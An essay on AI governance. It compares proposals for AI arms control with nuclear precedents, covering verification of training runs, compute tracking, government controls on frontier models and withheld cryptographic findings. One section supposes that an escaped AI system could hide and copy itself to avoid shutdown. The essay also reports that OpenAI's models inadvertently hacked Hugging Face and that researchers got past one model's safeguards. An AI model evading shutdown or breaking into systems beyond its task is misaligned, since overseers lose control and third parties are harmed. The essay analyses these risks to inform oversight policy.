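After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The same week, the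 United States tightened its chip restrictions, which now also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand. She argues that they are not arms control because they do not restrain anyone's AI development and include no verification. This seems right, but it is no reason to dismiss them. The hotline and the rules for ships at sea were also confidence-building measures, and they outlasted most of the arms treaties.

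### Treaty, renunciation or reciprocal steps

A treaty like START I would suit AI badly at present. START I took nine years to negotiate, and AI changes greatly within a year. Developers could also get around a limit on computing power by finding methods that do more with the same chips, much as the superpowers got around the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by putting several warheads on one missile. Two governments that disagree about the risk as much as those in the example would not sign a strict treaty.

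Unilateral renunciation works when a country hardly wants what it is giving up. Countries might hardly want a few uses of AI, such as letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they do want advanced AI as a whole.

A government can still make its own AI safer without waiting for other governments. Rendall and colleagues recommend this alongside cooperation. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke a race by rushing to win one. The United States could also share safety methods, as Kennedy's officials hoped to do with locks on warheads. But Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing the more complex nuclear safeguards required close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

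The reciprocal withdrawals that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991, without a treaty, are probably the best precedent for restraint with AI. The United States and China might each postpone a larger training run for three months if the other did the same. A government that suspected cheating could resume work, having lost only a few months. The two countries could also promise not to use AI to hack each other's nuclear command systems. That would protect nuclear deterrence, which makes being second in AI tolerable.

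The comparison is limited because Bush and Gorbachev gave up weapons they no longer wanted, while Trump and Xi both want better AI. The first steps would therefore have to be small, and the two governments would have to define them more carefully than Bush and Gorbachev defined "central storage". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but their main unfinished business there appears to be tariffs.

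## Checking limits on warheads, laboratories and AI computing

If the United States and China each promised to postpone a large training run, each would want to know whether the other had kept its word. Inspectors could check, but rivals have seldom agreed to let them in. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) gives the best general explanation.

Arming is expensive, so two rivals who could both hold back would usually both be better off. The difficulty is that inspectors checking compliance will also see things that are useful in a war, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. People often blame the fear of cheating instead, but a government can always prove that it is complying by opening enough of its territory. A deal therefore works only if inspectors have a good enough chance of catching violations to deter them, and if whatever else they learn is not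 so useful that their government would rather exploit it than keep the deal.

Suppose that a state gains 30 units by building a weapon in secret and loses 10 if its rival catches it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 75 percent. Suppose also that the rival would lose 20 units by attacking today, but that every 10 percentage points of detection gives it military information worth 3 units. At 75 percent, the information is worth 22.5 units, which exceeds the 20-unit loss, so the rival would do better to attack. The inspected state can safely allow only about 67 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, so no deal is possible. If better procedures reduce the information gained per 10 points from 3 units to 2, it is worth only 15 units at 75 percent, and a deal becomes possible.

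Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring leaked no secrets, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Each side would learn of any violation by the other at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing to one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Checking armies would have required inspections, which Britain feared would reveal how few weapons it had and make France doubt British promises of help. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office protected him from assassination, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes, and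 American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

The theory is harder to test than these cases suggest, because how much vital information inspections would expose is partly a matter of opinion. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s largely because they decided that their generals were protecting incompetence, not vital secrets. The leadership had changed more than the missiles had. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

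### Missiles, laboratories and data centres

How much inspectors need to see depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they will find more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

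Limits on long-range missiles became easy to check. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, unlike the space rockets, so American analysts could tell them apart from above. Above-ground nuclear tests are even more distinctive.

Biological laboratories are hard to check because military and civilian work look alike and inspections can expose unrelated secrets, as the visits to Biopreparat and Pfizer showed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and also place drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology in it. The only agreement they find on any of these technologies is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, but they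 are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much else.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because the features that make a system military will be hidden deep in its code and the same methods will be in use throughout the armed forces and the economy. They call these obstacles to arms control insurmountable. That seems right for a ban on military AI, but a limit on the amount of computing would not require anyone to tell military from civilian use. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan took the same approach, and would have made the uranium mine illegal whatever its purpose.

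Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have controlled tanks and military trucks in the 1930s by banning all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked such a ban easily, they add, but no economy could have done without motor vehicles. A limit on computing would likewise restrict a great deal of harmless work.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Hatz found that many proposals for AI treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. The comparison is strongest on supply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a 2024 study that described computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", with an extremely concentrated supply chain. Uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread over far more countries than the most advanced chip factories. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that most hardware does not yet have the built-in controls that chip-level governance would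 need. An agency that wanted to track every chip would also first have to find the ones that companies have already sold.

Large training runs also need a lot of equipment. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, about 100,000 of them would need three months to reach the threshold, and the chips alone would draw about 40 megawatts. Newer chips would need less space and power. But chips are small enough to smuggle, and someone could assemble a cluster in an ordinary-looking building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

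Chips emit nothing as revealing as radiation, and they leave no traces like the uranium particles that inspectors look for around centrifuges. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this method with the lack of any agreed physical test for AI.

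Electricity use is the nearest substitute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out a hidden workload as large as the most the machine could have done openly. With the strictest extra checks, which included re-running the declared work, the amount that could be hidden fell to about 6 percent of capacity. A data centre that could reach a threshold in three months at full capacity would then need over four years to reach it in secret, but one ten times as large would need only about five months.

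Chips are also not used up when they run. If someone diverts uranium from a reactor, the accounts show a shortage, but a company that uses its chips for a forbidden run still has the same number afterwards. Inspectors would therefore need a record of what the chips did as well as a count, but the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army.

Better algorithms further weaken the comparison between chips and uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics and has not changed much since 1945. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given AI ability by a factor of three each year, a job that needed 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 two years later. A fixed threshold would miss the smaller job, and an agency that kept lowering the threshold would have to monitor more and more ordinary businesses.

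The comparison fails once training is over. The model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, can be copied while the owner keeps the original. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen model can then be copied repeatedly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that secure hardware could prevent covert copying, but this would not help with a copy already on other machines.

AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. They are specialised equipment with legitimate uses, few companies can make the best ones, and what they produce matters most. Controls have to work before or during training, because inspectors may have nothing left to count afterwards.

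### An atomic agency for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. Hatz describes a related plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and keep essential inputs from states that stayed out. The plan resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would invite the same complaint, that a club of rich countries was dividing the world.

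Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) made the most careful early case that such checking could work. He looked at non-proliferation, limits on superpower arsenals and test bans, and found that the strongest widely used verification system in each area had no known major failures. Weaker early versions did fail. The negotiators who designed the first full nuclear safeguards assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, but this proved wrong in Iraq.

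Baker then listed the likely objections to inspecting AI chips and compared each with one that nuclear negotiators had overcome. Companies would dislike disclosing the locations of their data centres, but the superpowers had told each other where their missile bases were. Companies would also worry about letting inspectors near secret equipment, but under New START crews covered the warheads with soft material so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker roughly estimated that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, provided that nobody could use consumer chips to get around the rules.

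This optimism depended on engineers developing chips that could prove how they had been used without revealing private data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand later. The second step is good advice, since states gave inspectors stronger powers only after a near disaster in Iraq. The clean record of the best systems is only partly reassuring, because there were few known attempts to cheat on them and nobody can count the ones that succeeded.

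The engineering has advanced since 2023 but is not ready. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that produces cryptographic proof of which program it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that this proof might certify that a training run stayed below a threshold, or that a developer ran a particular safety test. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant equipment needed to trust readings from inside an opponent's chips does not yet exist.

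Another approach is to monitor a cluster's cables instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that does not rely on a processor both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the computers were used, but they would still have to determine whether that use was allowed.

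The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that applying arms control to AI is a category error, because arms control can count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general capability, and states compete over the chips, factories, skilled people and energy behind it. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governments should first learn to govern AI at home, which they consider harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

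NIPP's objection is sound against a treaty on "AI" but weaker against a treaty on large computing clusters, because inspectors can count them. A more serious problem is that an AI agency would be of little use unless it could inspect the two leading powers, which are the least likely to accept inspection. The IAEA has no power over the arsenals of the five official nuclear states, so the mutual inspections under the INF Treaty and START I are a better model.

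### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley analyzes a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run on covered chips above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop, so each would get only a warning of what the other was attempting. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to give such a warning. The agreement therefore suits two governments that expect to keep developing AI and fear surprise more than they value secrecy.

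National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical office run by both governments would receive a narrow set of these records, but not the models or the training data. Its staff would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for a supervised visit if the figures did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

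Even narrow records reveal a lot. A series of reports on total chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are, and visits might reveal which sites do military work or how fast the government could mobilise computing power in a crisis. An analyst could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The inspected government also has to consider what a rival's future AI might extract from records the rival stores today.

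Daley adds to Coe and Vaynman's theory by arguing that better software helps the office to spot a hidden training run but also helps a rival to learn secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Politicians who dislike the agreement can then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. During the test ban talks, opponents similarly seized on the possibility that a state could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavern. The method was real, but they chose the assumptions that made it look easiest.

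This cycle is plausible but not inevitable. Rival intelligence services already collect satellite images and job advertisements, so only the extra information in the agreement's own records should count against it. How much those records add depends partly on how they are reported. A statement every three months that no undeclared training run crossed the threshold would reveal much less than hourly readings from every site, though inspectors would need some way to trust it.

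Daley wants the system to separate evidence of compliance from all other information and to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept, which he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Daley also recommends that experts from both countries test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed. Seismologists did this over two decades for the comprehensive test ban, but AI would require much shorter rounds of testing.

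### What a training threshold misses

A developer could spread one training run over several companies or countries so that each site stayed below the limit. Inspectors would have to work out which jobs belonged to the same run and get cooperation from every country that hosted part of it. Splitting the run also makes training harder for the developer, because the sites must exchange data, and that traffic might reveal the run.

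The threshold also covers only training. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which is called inference-time scaling. A government that had declared every training run could still gain a new ability by running an old model on far more chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict the speed of connections between chips so that the chips could answer users' questions but not easily train a large model. That might help enforce a ban on training, but it would not limit dangerous use of existing models. Checking use directly would mean looking at what people ask the models to do. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the hardware proofs needed for a more private check are only partly available. Google, for example, sells secure virtual machines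 but does not offer such proof for answers from its Gemini models.

The timing of inspections matters as much as their coverage. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished it and copied the model, they are too late to stop it. They would have to monitor runs in progress, and governments would need penalties they could apply within days, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access.

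### Which limits resemble the test ban

| Limit on AI | What others could check | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centres | Construction and power supply, mostly from outside | Ban on atmospheric tests |
| Very large training runs | Chip records and power use, with some access | Limits on underground tests |
| Small or widely distributed runs | Little without broad access to ordinary businesses | Biological convention |
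| Research on better algorithms | Almost nothing | Biological convention |
| Using AI to design weapons or control military forces | Purpose, which may be visible only inside secret systems | Biological convention |
| Attacking another state with AI | The attack itself, though perhaps not who ordered it | Rules for ships at sea |

The last row reflects Vaynman and Volpe's advice to restrict behaviour where governments cannot verify limits on capability. But the victim then learns of a violation only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a minor intrusion but not for an attack on a nuclear command system.

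Large training runs are the most promising subject for a verifiable treaty, but they resemble underground nuclear tests more than atmospheric ones, because outsiders can detect activity without being sure what it is. The superpowers left underground tests out of their 1963 test ban because of that uncertainty. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting such tests to 150 kilotons, but it came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions. Sixteen years would be too long for a limit on computing, since the threshold would be obsolete well before then.

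The test ban also shows the risk of limiting only what others can see. Weapon designers moved their tests underground and kept improving their warheads. AI developers facing a limit on training would have good reason to invest in better algorithms and heavier use of existing models, where inspectors would have the least evidence.

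## Private developers, speed and loss of control in AI

Most of the developers who would have to obey a limit on training are private companies. Companies also built missiles and ran bomb plants during the Cold War, but they worked under government contract and could not sell warheads or decide when to use them. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of fissile material. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in other ways that may matter as much. It changes faster, it has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and an AI system might act against the people who run it.

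### Who decides to release a model

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons sees a parallel in the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. The company head's decision is harder in one respect, because a president knows roughly what a warhead will do, but a company learns what its model can do partly by watching customers use it.

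But company heads have less freedom than this suggests, because the government can step in. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

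*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to a hectic 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI, had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could do the same. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claim.

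Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers a foreigner who queries a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

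The administration has since intervened more routinely, but not more openly. In late June it pressed OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations at first, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August it reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October the public still did not know which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

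Private ownership is therefore less of an obstacle to restraint than it first appears, at least in the United States. Companies also sometimes hold back voluntarily. In September OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and said it would at first limit the model's strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

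But a treaty might require stopping a company from training a model, which is much harder than restricting who may use a finished one. The June order apparently relied on one AI developer's evidence against another, which shows how much the government depends on companies for information. A foreign government also has little reason to trust an American promise based on an unpublished framework. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law, and Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review models. Either change would make American commitments easier to believe.

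### Withholding discoveries in 1939 and 2026

In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists in New York and Paris not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, because the results would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, in March and April, and Szilard and his American colleagues then released their own. Within days of the second French paper, two German physicists wrote to their army about a possible new explosive.

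The physicists had more success from 1940, when American journals agreed to hold back papers on fission. Enrico Fermi's group did not publish its finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite, probably because of impurities, and their project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that this probably meant a bomb project.

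AI companies now face a similar choice over encryption, which depends on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* publicly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

By December the companies were much more guarded. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. VandeHei writes that they have not broken this encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

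The US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Officials feared that China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the agency is considering tighter restrictions.

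Nobody in this dispute seems to want the methods published now, but they disagree about whether to keep looking for weaknesses. The companies argue that finding them early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Another cryptographer, Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already replacing its older encryption.

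That replacement makes secrecy more useful than it was in 1939. A delay then could only postpone the bomb, since no city had a defence to install in the meantime. A delay now lets people switch to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. (It will not protect messages that spies have already recorded and can decrypt later.)

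But the secret is unlikely to last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third probably can, and it now knows there is something to find. The bombing of Hiroshima likewise revealed the most important secret of the Manhattan Project, that a bomb would work.

### Eighteen years to a hotline

Almost 18 years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the hotline agreement, and more than 24 before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. AI can change a great deal in less than a year. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup.

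A single test is a narrow measure of progress, and nuclear weapons also improved quickly at first. The first hydrogen bomb came only seven years after Hiroshima. But the technology then changed slowly enough that negotiators could spend years on a treaty and it would still cover most of the weapons they cared about, whereas negotiators on AI would have much less time.

But diplomacy doesn't have to be as slow as the 18 years suggest, because for much of that time the two governments were not trying very hard to agree. Once they wanted an agreement, they could move fast. The hotline took about six months from proposal to signature, negotiators settled the final text of the test ban in ten days, and Gorbachev answered Bush's 1991 withdrawals in eight days. It took much longer for both leaders to want a deal, and in 1963 this followed a crisis that could have killed millions of people.

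AI could speed up some of the work by translating and comparing drafts, or by looking for errors in technical claims such as the American earthquake figures that held up the test ban talks. But those figures went uncorrected because they were secret, and faster analysis would not have changed that. If drafting and technical work had taken up 30 percent of the nine years spent on START I, and AI had made this part ten times faster, the treaty would still have taken more than six and a half years. Leaders would still have had to persuade their generals and legislatures, and neither government would have relied on advice from the other's model. AI is more likely to help governments that already want an agreement than to persuade reluctant ones to seek one.

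### Disasters that led to agreements and disasters that did not

The atomic bombings of August 1945 showed everyone what the weapon could do to a city, but the plans for international control still failed. Shared evidence of harm is therefore not enough to produce an agreement.

Accidents at nuclear power plants suggest what else leads governments to act. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and harmed no other country, and no treaty followed. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout set off alarms at a Swedish plant two days later. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of accidents and one on helping the victims. They could move quickly because the source was obvious, several countries had suffered, and the IAEA already had experts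 whom both sides in the Cold War would work with. The conventions were also easier to agree on because they did not require anyone to close a reactor or make it safer.

The treaty that protects the ozone layer was more demanding. Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases might destroy ozone, and manufacturers resisted limits for about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. By then DuPont, the largest manufacturer, expected to sell substitutes and supported international limits. By contrast, after COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join. Governments still dispute how the pandemic began.

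An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed, more than Chernobyl. If a model helped to shut down a power grid, investigators might have to work out whether to blame its developer, its user or a thief who had copied it. The companies with the evidence would have reasons to withhold it. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical experts and trust among rivals, although governments could start building one before they need it.

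Smaller warnings have had some effect. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Western intelligence agencies had given a similar timescale in a joint statement in June, quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

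There is now fairly broad agreement about cyberattacks, at least among Western governments and the larger companies, but much less about whether AI could escape human control. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers put it at 10 percent or more. Opinions have probably shifted since, but many researchers working on the same technology clearly disagreed about how dangerous it was.

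However, leaders may not need a disaster before they act. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, likens AI more to nuclear winter than to nuclear war itself. Nuclear winter is the uncertain chain of climate effects that might follow such a war, and nobody has observed one. Scientists predicted it from computer models in the 1980s and argued about how severe it would be, yet Gorbachev later said their work had influenced him. Leaders can act on a prediction if they trust the people who make it, though Gorbachev already wanted to reduce his arsenal.

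### Why deterrence does not reach an escaped system

An AI system that pursued a goal might hide if being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. A warhead can explode by accident, and a false alarm can lead people to launch it, but it has no goals and so cannot try to avoid being dismantled. Likewise, the faulty chip that showed missiles on American screens in 1980 could not hide from the engineers looking for it.

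Deterrence works on an opponent who has something to lose and believes that holding back will protect it. Soviet and American leaders had cities, armies and their own lives to protect, and each government knew where the other's were. An escaped AI system might have nothing comparable. Its overseers might not know its goals, so they could not tell which threats would matter to it. They also might not know where it was, because model weights can be copied. If a system had copies on 20 machines and defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each, they would have only a 12 percent chance of finding them all, and any copy they missed could make more.

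Treaties have a similar limit because they depend on governments that can sign, admit inspectors and suffer if others stop trusting them. An escaped AI system would not be a party to a treaty, though two governments could agree to help each other shut it down.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems would gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict. This might work with systems roughly as powerful as the people they dealt with. It looks much less reliable with a system that could simply take what it wanted, or that had goals money could not advance.

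A better reply is that treaties and threats can still influence the people who build AI before a system escapes their control. Those people have a stronger reason to cooperate than the owners of a bomb did, because an escaped system would endanger their own country too. Biology is a closer precedent than nuclear weapons. In 1977 an influenza strain that had not circulated for about twenty years spread around the world, probably after a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Nobody can deter a virus, so governments rely on secure laboratories, early detection and vaccines. The equivalents for AI would be testing before release, restricted access to outside networks and reliable ways to switch a system off. Unlike a virus, an AI system might plan ways around these measures, so they would have to withstand such attempts.

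The evidence from 2026 is limited. The attack on Hugging Face confirms that models can break into another company's computers without their developer intending it, and OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. This was a serious failure of supervision, but far less serious than losing the ability to correct or stop a system.

### Whether AI is a weapon at all

Some critics think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, and "not a weapon at all". Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so governments could design their controls mainly for the bomb. Most uses of AI will be commercial, and even most military uses will be in areas such as logistics and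 decision support.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even one old bomb changes how others treat it. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with performance, so there is no single threshold for a treaty to enforce. Export controls work only while the countries imposing them have something that others cannot get elsewhere. The lead in advanced chips is temporary, smugglers already get around the controls, and free models may soon be good enough for most purposes. They would rather extend bodies that already set standards for particular industries, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

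Horowitz and Kahn make a strong case against copying the IAEA, and most of the AI in daily use probably needs only the ordinary regulation they recommend. Their argument is a weaker case against taking any lessons from weapons. A dangerous model that others can easily obtain is harder to control but just as dangerous. Aviation regulators also learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, which works only if the world can survive the first one. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their argument therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes. A year after they wrote, the American government was treating two commercial models as controlled exports.

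Chemistry is also a general-purpose technology, but governments still banned chemical weapons in a 1993 convention. Its inspectors visit commercial plants that make fertiliser, plastics and medicines. They can do so because governments agreed on lists of the most dangerous substances and their ingredients, with a general ban on hostile use to cover the rest. AI has no agreed list of this kind yet.
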